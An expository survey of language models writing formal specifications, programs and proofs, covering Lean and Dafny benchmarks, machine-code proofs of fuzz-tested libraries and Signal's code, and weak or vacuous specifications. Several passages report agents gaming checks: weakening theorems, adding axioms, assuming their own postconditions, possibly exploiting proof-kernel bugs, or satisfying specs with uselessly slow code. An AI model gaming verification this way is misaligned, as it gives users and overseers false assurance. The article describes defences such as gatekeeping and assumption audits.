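- *Writing all three.* The model receives a request in ordinary language and writes the specification, the program and the proof.

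In the second task, the model can choose a program that is easy to prove correct. In the third, it can also choose what to prove, so an accepted proof alone no longer shows that the program does what the user wanted.

VERINA is a set of 189 Lean problems from 2025. Each problem has a description, a specification and a reference program, so researchers can use it for any of the three tasks, which makes the scores for these tasks easy to mix up.

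| Source of result | What the model wrote | Model | Limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 vericoding benchmark | Code and proof | Nine models combined | Five attempts each | 25.4% |
| Yao | Code and proof | GPT-5.4 | 50 calls | 96.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Code and proof, using a required algorithm | GPT-5.5 | $30 and three hours | 77.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | Proof only | GPT-5.6 Terra | $30 | 100% |

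The first two rows are the fairest measure of progress because the task is the same. In 2025, nine models together solved about a quarter of the problems, counting a problem if any of them solved it. By May 2026, one model with a better loop and a larger budget had solved nearly all of them. Li and colleagues had noticed that agents sometimes met the specifications with extremely slow programs, so they told the agents which algorithm or speed to aim for and counted a solution only if it complied. Because this test was stricter, the 77.2% doesn't show that P³ is worse than Yao's agent.

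The 100% is for proofs alone. Yao and colleagues obtained it with CoCo-Prover, which is designed to prove as much as possible for the least money. At each step, it chooses whether to run automatic tactics that need no model, attempt the proof directly, add a helper lemma, or check whether the current goal is false or too expensive to prove. The 189 proofs cost $245 in total with GPT-5.6 Terra and $80, or about 42 cents each, with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

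Short functions are therefore no longer much of a test of proving given code correct, but larger projects still are. *Vero* (2026) collects 43 tasks made from real repositories, each with several interdependent files. On the proof-only version, Yao and colleagues solved 26 with CoCo-Prover and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ordinary coding agents solved at most three. *Vero* attributes the difficulty to organising work across a whole repository rather than to proving individual steps. The results with CoCo-Prover fit this explanation, because it tracks dependencies between lemmas and reuses them. In a separate test on 30 short problems, preventing it from proposing helper lemmas raised the cost by 42% and lost three of the proofs.

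### From a request to a proved program

CLEVER, another Lean benchmark from 2025, tests the whole path from a request to a proof on 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. It also checks the model's specification, by requiring a proof that it is logically equivalent to a hidden reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed only one problem in 600 seconds or less. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with three coding agents and audited the benchmark at the same time. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be flawed, and CLEVER's authors agreed. The results depend heavily on what counts as success:

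| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and proof for a sound reference specification (78 problems) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 67.9% |
| All three, with a specification proved equivalent to the reference (161 problems) | 34% | 35% | 22% |
| All three, with the model's own specification judged valid (157 problems) | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

The second row is CLEVER's own measure, and it is low mainly because many references are wrong or reflect only one of several reasonable readings. The third row avoids this problem, but it counts the better of two runs and relies on the agents' judgement of whether a specification fits the request. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its judgements reliable. The agents' true ability on short functions is probably much closer to the third row than to the second.

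Yao and colleagues report that CoCo-Prover produced proofs for all 161 CLEVER problems, using programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had written beforehand and the team had checked by hand. But the audit found four problems that can't be solved as written, two of which depend on unproved mathematical conjectures. The two results seem to conflict unless they are for different versions of the benchmark.

Smaller open models can now do some of this work too. Erfan and colleagues created NL2VC-60, a set of 60 contest problems with Dafny solutions that took them about 350 hours to write. They tested seven open models on 11 of the problems. Given only the description, five models produced nothing that Dafny accepted, while Gemma 4 31B succeeded on six problems within five attempts. GPT-OSS 120B succeeded on none from the description alone, seven when the prompt also included the function's name, inputs and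 outputs, and nine when it could also make up to ten repairs. Gemma's best result was ten of 11, reported as 90.91%, but with so few problems, each one changes the success rate by about nine percentage points. Because the models wrote their own specifications, Erfan and colleagues also ran the programs on outside test cases.

VeriBench gives the model a Python program instead of an English description. The model has to translate the program into Lean and write a specification and a proof for it.

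The largest of these projects is an interpreter for RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can carry out. Fang and Xiong gave Claude Opus 4.7 the RISC-V manual's descriptions of 47 basic instructions and a limit of 30 minutes. Without further help, the agent wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, including the specifications and proofs. A separate tool then converted the program into 2,848 lines of C++. The whole run used about 21 million tokens.

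One instruction jumps to a new address and saves the address to return to. The agent proved that this instruction computes both addresses correctly, that the new one is always even, and that memory and all the other registers stay the same. The proofs don't cover the conversion to C++ or the 88 lines of ordinary C++ that handle input and output. The finished interpreter passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours under a fuzzer without crashing. But the model wrote both the tests and the specifications, so a misreading of the manual could have affected both.

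When Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, the agent wrote 2,070 lines but didn't finish the proofs in time. The solver kept timing out without indicating why, and the agent tried one change after another. In Rocq, it could see which part of a proof was still open. They conclude that proof assistants suit agents better, but they report only one run with each tool. Earlier results suggested the opposite. The model used in VerMCTS did worse in Coq than in Dafny, and in the 2025 vericoding benchmark, Lean had the lowest success rate of the three languages, at 27%. Perhaps weaker models needed the solver to fill in the steps, while current ones can write the steps themselves and gain more from detailed error reports.

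## Two large proofs about compiled software

The RISC-V interpreter from Fang and Xiong's experiment was new code, so the agent could write it in whatever way made the proof easiest. Most software people rely on already exists, and nobody wrote it with proofs in mind. In late 2026, two teams had language models write proofs about existing software. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, proved that test programs built from 123 open-source libraries don't crash. Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Both teams worked on *machine code*, the instructions that a compiler produces and a processor carries out.

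### Why the proofs are about machine code

Suppose a C version of `largest` takes a list of one-byte numbers. A compiler might turn its loop into these five RISC-V instructions:

```
loop: lb   a3, 0(a0)      # load the entry at address a0
      ble  a3, a2, next   # skip one line if it isn't larger than best
      mv   a2, a3         # otherwise it becomes the new best
next: addi a0, a0, 1      # move to the next address
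      bne  a0, a1, loop   # repeat until a0 reaches a1
```

Registers `a0` to `a3` are small storage slots inside the processor. Here `a0` holds the address of the current entry, `a1` the address just after the last entry, and `a2` the value of `best`. A proof about this code needs a *semantics*, a mathematical description of what each instruction does to the registers and memory. In the semantics, `addi a0, a0, 1` adds 1 to `a0`, moves the processor to the next instruction, and leaves everything else the same.

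The proof then uses invariants, as in Dafny. To show that the first instruction never reads outside the list, it is enough to prove that `a0` lies between the start of the list and the last entry whenever the processor reaches `loop`. Each pass raises `a0` by 1, and the last instruction jumps back only if `a0` hasn't reached `a1`, so if the invariant holds on one pass, it holds on the next. It must also hold on the first pass, but it doesn't when the list is empty. In that case `a0` equals `a1` from the start, so the loop reads the byte after the list, raises `a0` past `a1`, and keeps reading memory. Anyone trying to write this proof would be unable to prove the empty-list case and would discover the bug.

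The same argument works on the C source and is much shorter there. But a proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translated the source correctly. This makes the compiler part of the *trusted base*, everything that must be right, without being proved, for the proof to apply to the running program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for a similar project at the security firm Zellic. Another reason is that a method for machine code works for programs in any language, including hand-optimised machine code. Owners of existing software also don't have to rewrite it in a language designed for verification.

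The proof applies to only one compiled file. A new version of the compiler may choose different registers or reorder the instructions, and then someone has to adapt the proof. The proof also applies to only one kind of processor. Anthropic and Theorem used RISC-V, but most desktop computers use x86 processors and most phones use Arm. Someone who runs an x86 version of the same library has good evidence that it won't crash, but no proof, because the compiler produced that version separately. Leip describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V. The first result from the Zellic project, published in October 2026, covers a single x86 program running on Linux from start to finish.

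Other teams still prefer to verify source code. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, has described a project called Signal Shot that does this for Signal's library. He says a tool called Aeneas translates the library's Rust code into Lean, and AI helps prove the translated code correct. Such proofs don't depend on one compiled file, but users have to trust both Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

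Anthropic and Theorem started with tests that developers had already written. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library in it has one or more *entry points*, short functions that pass the fuzzer's data to the library. An entry point for `largest` could look like this:

```c
int test_one_input(const signed char *data, size_t size) {
    if (size == 0) return 0;
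    signed char best = largest(data, size);
    for (size_t i = 0; i < size; i++)
        assert(data[i] <= best);
    return 0;
}
```

This test becomes a theorem if we replace "the inputs that the fuzzer tried" with "every input". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

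Reusing the tests saved the team from writing a specification for each library, but the theorems can't be stronger than the tests. The assertion above also holds for the faulty `largest` that starts with `best = 0`, so Claude could prove the theorem for that version too.

The theorems also describe a simplified computer. Each program runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time), with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux in place of the real system. The program file contains its own copy of all the library code it uses. A report on the Russian-language technology news site OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), lists the risks that this leaves out: errors that arise when several threads run at once, errors from loading libraries while a program runs, and hardware faults. A theorem limited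 to 64 MB also would not rule out a bug like the one in the C-to-Rust experiment by Kim and colleagues, where one translation went wrong only on strings with billions of characters.

The team proved theorems for 239 entry points, which took about 180 million lines of Rocq according to OpenNET. In OpenNET's example, a program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a total of a billion lines, but OpenNET's total fits this example better. It averages about 750,000 lines per entry point, while a billion would average over four million. Even 180 million lines are too many for a person to review, but no one has to review them.

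When a proof fails because the program is wrong, the place where it fails points to the bug, as with the empty list. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. The fixes are probably the project's most useful result so far, since they benefit every user of a library, whatever processor they have.

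It also means some of the theorems are about repaired versions of the libraries and don't apply to the copies people had installed at the time. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for programs that Claude couldn't prove correct. The 239 entry points are therefore the successes from a larger set and don't show how often an attempt succeeds.

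Two further proofs cover more than crashes. Claude proved that the code for the zlib compression format in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the format's public standard. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. That proof can't show whether the description is right, so the team used differential testing to check both the description and the interpreter. They ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on the new interpreter and on CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences all came from known edge cases.

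### Proving that Signal's code keeps messages secret

For Signal, a program that never crashes is not enough, because code can leak a secret without any visible failure. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure on paper, but a program that implements it may, for example, skip a signature check or forget to erase an old key. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, set out to prove that the compiled code provides the protocol's security. Their system has four parts:

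1. An agent writes specifications of the code in Lean, with people guiding it.
2. A formal semantics describes the instructions of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design that most phones use.
3. A team of prover agents searches for proofs on its own.
4. A gatekeeping step accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

The last step guards against agents that finish a hard proof by weakening the theorem or adding an axiom.

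*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes similar rules for proofs about source code. While agents work on a proof, they can't edit the specifications, the axioms or the program, and any such change needs a person's approval. The agents first write a theorem for every Rust function and leave the proofs open. People and separate agents then review the main theorems before proving begins. This order makes it more likely that someone will notice a missing precondition before an agent has spent hours on proofs that depend on it.

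#### What the code is supposed to guarantee

Before two people can exchange messages on Signal, their phones have to agree on a secret key. They do this with a procedure called PQXDH, whose design takes into account attackers who record messages today and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer. A second procedure, the Triple Ratchet, then keeps changing the keys as the conversation goes on. The proofs cover four properties:

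- *Handshake secrecy* means that an attacker can't learn the key from the first exchange.
- *Authentication* means that a message really comes from the person it seems to come from.
- *Forward secrecy* means that an attacker who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security* means that the conversation becomes secure again after a theft, once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys.

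Such properties hold only under assumptions about cryptography, and the team used two kinds of proof that make different ones. In a *computational* proof, the attacker can run any algorithm that finishes in a reasonable time. The proof shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its *primitives*, the basic operations it is built from, such as encryption and digital signatures. If the attacker's chances of breaking two primitives are ε₁ and ε₂, a typical theorem states that the chance of breaking the protocol is at most

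*n*₁ε₁ + *n*₂ε₂,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ depend on how often the protocol uses each primitive. Nobody has proved that ε₁ and ε₂ are small for the primitives in common use. Cryptographers believe it because years of attacks have failed.

A *symbolic* proof treats encryption as perfect. It represents an encrypted message as an expression such as enc(*m*, *k*). The attacker can intercept, copy and recombine messages, but can recover *m* from this expression only with the key *k*. Symbolic proofs are therefore simpler, but they assume more. They can model an attacker with a quantum computer by letting the attacker work out private keys from public ones wherever the protocol uses older public-key methods.

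EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover message confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers. Only a separate symbolic proof, which makes more generous assumptions about encryption, covers a future quantum attacker. It shows that the handshake stays secret from that attacker.

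#### How much of Signal the proofs cover

The team wrote a small command-line program that uses `libsignal`, Signal's reference implementation, to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The proofs are about this compiled program rather than the whole app or library, so they don't cover group chats. They also exclude key generation, so the theorems would still be true if a phone produced predictable keys that an attacker could guess.

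Even so, `libsignal` is a much harder target than the short functions in most benchmarks, and the team left its code unmodified. Others had already produced proofs about cryptography in machine code. For example, Nasrabadi's doctoral thesis (2025) presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying the security of protocol implementations on Arm and RISC-V processors. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

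The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. (The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million".) The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics, which Lean can't check because a mistake in them would change what the theorems mean. At 100 lines an hour, a person would need about 260 hours to read the specifications and semantics, and about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read the proofs.

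To test whether the theorems could detect real mistakes, the team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. For each version, they produced a machine-checked proof that it violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Such a proof is stronger evidence of a bug than a failed attempt to prove the theorem, since a prover can fail on a correct program. The two proofs also show that the symbolic specification is strong enough to rule out both bugs. The team tested only these two known bugs, and they didn't test the computational theorems this way.

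### Weeks of work against person-years

The usual example of how much work such proofs take is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of expert work per line of code.

| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
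|---|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 8,700 lines of C | 239 RISC-V test programs from 123 libraries | One AArch64 program that uses `libsignal` |
| What the proof shows | The kernel does what its specification requires | No crash, memory error or failed assertion on inputs under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication in conversations between two people |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 180 million | About 6.5 million |
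| Trusted without proof | The compiler and hardware, among other things | Models of RISC-V and Linux, the translated tests, the hardware | 26,000 lines of specifications and semantics, assumptions about cryptography, the hardware |
| Reported effort | 20 person-years | A few weeks | Four weeks |

In the last row, the figure for seL4 is the total work of everyone involved, while the other two are calendar time, so they can't be compared directly. The Signal paper has nine authors, and four weeks of full-time work by all of them would be about eight person-months. Anthropic's announcement has 15 authors, whose work would come to a little over one person-year if they also worked full time and "a few weeks" means four. These rough estimates leave out other staff, the computing and probably much of the time spent building the tools. Even if the true figures were several times higher, both projects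 would still have taken far less human work than seL4.

The fall in cost is less clear for equally demanding theorems. The seL4 specification describes everything the kernel should do, so proving that the code follows it rules out wrong results as well as crashes. Most of the theorems from Anthropic and Theorem rule out only crashes, memory errors and failures of existing assertions. Their zlib proof and the Signal proofs, which have to track secrets through thousands of instructions, are more comparable to seL4's.

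The proof line counts are a poor guide to difficulty. Machine code needs more steps than C, and an agent has little reason to keep a proof short if only the proof kernel will check it. Experts wrote the seL4 proofs, so they had to understand each one. In AlphaProof Code, people guided the writing of the specifications, and the agents marked about 1% of the code for closer human review. This leaves people much less code to examine closely, though the benefit depends partly on the agents marking the right 1%.

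Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that people could afford to verify far more software if formal verification became much cheaper. Within a year, Anthropic and Theorem had covered parts of 123 libraries in a single project. Keeping proofs up to date takes additional work. The seL4 proofs have needed more work for each new type of processor, and *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the company Proofcraft has finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Proofs about machine code need updating more often, because every new release of `libsignal` compiles to a different file. Agents could probably reuse much of the old proof, but the four weeks Google DeepMind reported were for one version of one program.

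## When the specification is wrong or says too little

Lean can check every step of the Signal proofs, but it can't check whether the specification they start from is the right one. The same problem arises with very short programs. Here is the faulty largest-number function in Dafny, with the single postcondition that the result is at least 0:

```dafny
method Largest(numbers: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
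  requires |numbers| > 0
  ensures best >= 0
{
  best := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |numbers|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |numbers|
    invariant best >= 0
  {
    if numbers[i] > best { best := numbers[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Dafny accepts this program. `best` starts at 0 and can only rise, so the invariant holds on every pass and implies the postcondition when the loop ends. The proof is valid, but the function returns 0 for [-4, -2].

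The corrected function, which starts with `numbers[0]`, fails this check because it returns -2 for the same list. A model in a verify-repair loop would receive an error report about a correct program, and could reintroduce the bug by setting `best` to 0.

Other weak specifications are harder to spot. Suppose the author requires that no entry exceed the result but forgets to require that the result be in the list. Dafny can then verify the faulty function, the corrected one, and a function that adds 1 to the right answer.

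A *vacuous specification* is so weak that wrong programs satisfy it. In the extreme case, every program satisfies it, because the postcondition is always true or no input meets the precondition.

A valid proof can mislead people in three ways:

- *The specification doesn't match the intention.* Both specifications above have this fault. An ambiguous request can also lead to it.
- *The formal model doesn't match the program.* Some proofs are about a description of the program, and the description may leave something out.
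- *The trusted base contains an error.* For example, the proof checker may have a bug that lets it accept a false theorem.

These problems are older than language models. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites a study by Fonseca and colleagues that found faults in the specifications of three formally verified distributed systems.

### Verified programs without a postcondition

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three levels of check for a Dafny program:

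1. Dafny accepts the program.
2. The program has at least one postcondition.
3. At least one postcondition refers to a condition defined in a separate specification file.

They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, which a compiler then translated into Python. Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published this method in 2025. The last two columns of the table give shares of the accepted programs.

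| Tasks | Dafny accepts | Has a postcondition | Postcondition refers to the separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The prompt is probably the main reason for the drop. Its example program has no postcondition and puts the expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. For about nine in ten programs, Dafny had proved properties such as loop termination but no general statement about the output.

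Most of the programs were nevertheless right. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's tests. Dafny's acceptance adds little to the evidence from those tests.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference to the separate specification doesn't prove that a postcondition is empty. The correct Dafny version of `Largest` would fail the third check because both its conditions are written directly in the method. A postcondition that refers to a separately defined condition would pass even if that condition were always true. The second column of percentages is therefore better evidence of missing specifications than the third.

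The researchers' own system, VCG, enforces the third check. They added this check after an internal audit in which about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed it. They then used VCG to produce Rust programs and ran hidden tests on those whose components had all passed both Dafny and the third check. Of these programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed the tests on MBPP-Rust, a set of short tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems.

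Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but the problem could also come from the translation into Rust, the code that runs the tests, or the tests themselves. The study doesn't separate these causes.

The researchers also tested the specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests. The precondition had to be equivalent to a reference, and the postcondition had to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Only 535 of the specifications (40.7%) met these requirements. In this experiment, the model was apparently much better at writing correct programs than at specifying them.

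### How good are specifications written by models?

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested specifications that models wrote for 762 Rust functions. One function returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. A generated postcondition required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to be in the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the postcondition would accept [9].

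Verus accepted 7,134 of the 13,716 generated files. Wang and colleagues excluded 53 because they lacked an executable version of the required function. For each of the other 7,081, they checked whether the specification was vacuous, whether it correctly accepted or rejected sample inputs and outputs, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

That figure probably makes the specifications look worse than they are. A failed equivalence proof may only mean that Verus couldn't find a proof, and a specification can differ from the reference by being stronger. Verus proved 69.4% of the accepted specifications at least as strong as the reference and 46.8% equivalent to it. About 24% showed firmer evidence of a fault, usually a sample on which the specification gave the wrong verdict. About 1.5% were completely vacuous.

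The references weren't fully reliable either. The researchers picked out 61 suspicious ones, and reviewers marked 36 as possibly defective. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are well behind the best current ones.

A higher acceptance rate didn't reliably mean better specifications. Under the same workflow, Verus's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama, but Wang and colleagues found no clear difference in how well the models' specifications matched the references. A fuller specification also gives a model more to prove, so Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, count a task as solved only if the specification covers every required condition and the code verifies against that same specification. They found that the models' own specifications were a major bottleneck.

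With VeriFast, a verifier for C programs that handle memory through pointers, most failures came instead from poor knowledge of the verifier, such as its syntax and its rules for memory. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, gave models 303 functions along with their intended behaviour, in English or in formal notation. The models preserved that behaviour in 92% of the preconditions and postconditions, but only 31.4% of the functions passed VeriFast. In a sample of failures, poor knowledge of the verifier caused 94% of the errors. These errors waste time, but VeriFast catches them, whereas it does not catch a postcondition that is too weak.

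Low scores for writing specifications can also be misleading. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems. To pass, a specification had to accept all the right outputs and none of the wrong ones, and a model had to prove in Rocq that it accepted each right output. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28.05% of the problems and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.22%. Gemini also tried to prove that specifications written and reviewed by experts accepted the right outputs, but succeeded on only 30.49% of the problems. The low scores therefore partly reflect how hard the proofs were.

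### Specifications that copy a bug or hide it

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of specification that let a faulty program pass. A *weak* specification is too loose to expose the bug, while a *misled* one follows the faulty code. For example, a model that has seen the faulty `largest` might specify that the result is 0 or the largest number, whichever is greater, which is exactly what the faulty function returns. One remedy in the paper is to have the model work out the expected conditions from the request before it looks at the code.

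A model can also remove an error that it was supposed to preserve. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this *silent correction*. It studied systems that translate steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean so that a prover can check them. One deliberately wrong step was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the right answer is 45. A system called Kimina declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. When the step had the right answer, Kimina correctly made *x* a real number.

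The researchers took 12,784 reasoning steps, had a model introduce an error into each, and tested whether a prover could prove the Lean translations of the faulty steps. All four systems trained specially to translate steps into Lean often turned wrong steps into provable statements. Goedel, which was the best of the four at translating correct steps, did this most often of the four on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it less often.

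Cornish and colleagues suggest that training systems to produce provable statements encourages this. Their results are about mathematics, but a model could remove a bug in the same way while translating a program into a formal language. The proof would then apply to the repaired program.

### When the formal model describes another system

Distributed systems, in which several computers work together, are often too complicated to prove correct line by line. Engineers instead write a smaller model in TLA+, a language for describing a system's possible states and the steps between them. A tool called TLC then searches those states for violations of properties the system should have.

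*Can LLMs Model Real World Systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the team behind the benchmark SysMoBench, describes an early attempt to have Claude model Etcd in TLA+. Etcd is a data store whose servers use a protocol called Raft to agree on their contents. Claude's model passed the syntax checks and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the model from the appendix of the Raft paper and contained very little about how Etcd works.

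To detect such cases, *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares formal models with the real code of eleven systems. It records each system running and checks whether the model allows the recorded steps. It also tests whether the model satisfies the properties expected of the system. On average, leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax, about 46% for conformance to the real system and 41% for its expected properties.

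Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, had two mistakes in how the servers elect a leader. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the model kept both, so it could reach states that never occur in ZooKeeper. The real code also lets a server catch up when it receives a message from a later election round and then process the message. Servers in the model could not process such messages, so the model left out states that ZooKeeper enters in every election round. Extra states can cause false alarms, but missing states are more dangerous because checking the model cannot reveal bugs in them.

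The 46% applies to language models without an agent's tools. SIGOPS reports that coding agents such as Claude Code are already strong at this work because they can explore the source code. The team's own agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance and expected properties on the current tasks. But a full score covers only the behaviour in the recorded runs. In one run, the program never used a particular lock operation, so the test did not check that part of the model.

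In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) recommend replacing the language model's translation with a mechanical one based on a defined meaning for the programming language. If engineers find a mistake in a translation rule, they can fix every case at once. Differential testing of the translated model against the original program takes less work and catches some translation errors, but it doesn't prove the two equivalent.

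### Errors below the proof

A proof file can enlarge the trusted base. In Verus, `assume` makes the verifier accept a statement as true without proof. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a generated proof that assumes the postcondition it was supposed to prove. The researchers catch this by listing the file's unproved assumptions before and after the model's work and looking for additions.

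A bug in the proof checker is harder to find because the file may look normal. Proof assistants keep their kernels small partly for this reason, but kernels have still had such bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of past errors that could have let someone prove a false statement.

Language models make these bugs more concerning. A person writing a proof is unlikely to trigger one by accident, but an agent may try thousands of variations and keep whatever the checker accepts, especially if training has rewarded the model for accepted proofs.

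According to Keles, people discussing new Lean proofs now consider the possibility that a model exploited a bug in the kernel. A tool called Comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs. It checks that the submitted proof proves the expected theorem and uses only permitted axioms. Rechecking the proof with an independently written kernel gives some protection against a bug in one of the two kernels.

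### Testing a specification on examples

Trying a specification on a few right and wrong outputs can reveal its faults. Suppose a program should return the largest entry in a list. For [-4, -2], the condition that the result is at least 0 accepts the wrong answer 0 and rejects the right answer -2. The condition that no entry exceeds the result accepts -2 but also accepts 0, so it is incomplete.

Dafny can do this without running the program. When it verifies code that calls a method, it uses only the method's preconditions and postconditions, not its body. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) uses this feature to test specifications. If a test asserts that `Largest([5, 3, 7])` is 7 but the postcondition guarantees only that the result is at least 0, Dafny can't prove the assertion.

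Wang and colleagues measured how many faults such examples catch by making small changes to specifications that matched their references. Their sample cases detected 334 of 415 weakened postconditions (80%) and 391 of 394 preconditions that excluded valid inputs. Some changes went undetected in specifications with overlapping conditions, where the sample inputs still violated one of the remaining conditions.

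It is hard to invent unusual inputs and wrong outputs that test a specification well. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) takes some of its test cases from the contest site Codeforces, where contestants devise inputs called "hacks" to break other people's programs. These hacks exposed faults that the official tests missed. A language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26% of the faults that the test cases caught.

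*DafnyCert* instead looks for two programs that both satisfy the specification but give different outputs for the same valid input. For the condition "at least 0", the faulty `Largest` and a function that always returns 0 are such a pair, because they return 7 and 0 on [5, 3, 7]. Anyone can verify both programs, run them and see that the specification doesn't determine the answer. To find these pairs, the tool makes small changes to a program and keeps the versions that still pass verification.

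Two different outputs can both be correct. If a function returns the position of the largest number in a list, either position is right for [7, 7]. A person still has to decide whether the specification was meant to allow both.

### Comparing code, description and conditions

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) checks whether a program, its English description and its formal conditions all agree. Dafny checks that the code satisfies the conditions. In five further checks, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three from another, and Clover compares the reconstruction with the original. It compares programs by running them on a few inputs, uses Dafny to prove that formal conditions are equivalent, and uses GPT-4 to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

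A weak specification usually fails because it doesn't contain enough information. If GPT-4 is given only "the result is at least 0", nothing in the specification indicates that the function should find the largest number.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs. It accepted 45 of the correct versions when each check had one attempt and 52 (87%) when each had ten. They also wrote four faulty versions of each program. Every faulty version satisfied its own formal conditions, so Dafny alone would have accepted it, but Clover rejected all 240. The true rate of false acceptance could still be about 1%, given the number of trials. Models' accidental faults may also be harder to spot than faults researchers introduce on purpose.

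Clover also checked the 33 suitable programs from an existing set of hand-translated Dafny programs. It accepted 24, all of them correct. Six of the nine it rejected were faulty, including one with a postcondition that was too weak.

The description has to determine one correct output for every input, which excludes many useful programs. If the code, the description and the conditions all share the same misreading, it can also go undetected.

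### Having people review the meaning

Users who can't read code can check a plain-language version of it. Software can translate each line of a program into a sentence with one exact meaning, using mostly fixed rules. For the faulty `largest`, the result might start like this:

1. Set the best number so far to 0.
2. Go through the numbers in the list one at a time.
3. If a number is greater than the best so far, make it the new best.

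A user who reads the first sentence may well ask what happens if every number is negative. A model can compare the sentences with the original request and point out any that may not match. Once the user approves the sentences, a verifier can check the code against properties drawn from them.

The fixed rules matter because a model writing freely might describe what the code should do instead of what it does. Line-by-line documentation gets longer as the program does, so this method works best for short programs or the most important parts of long ones.

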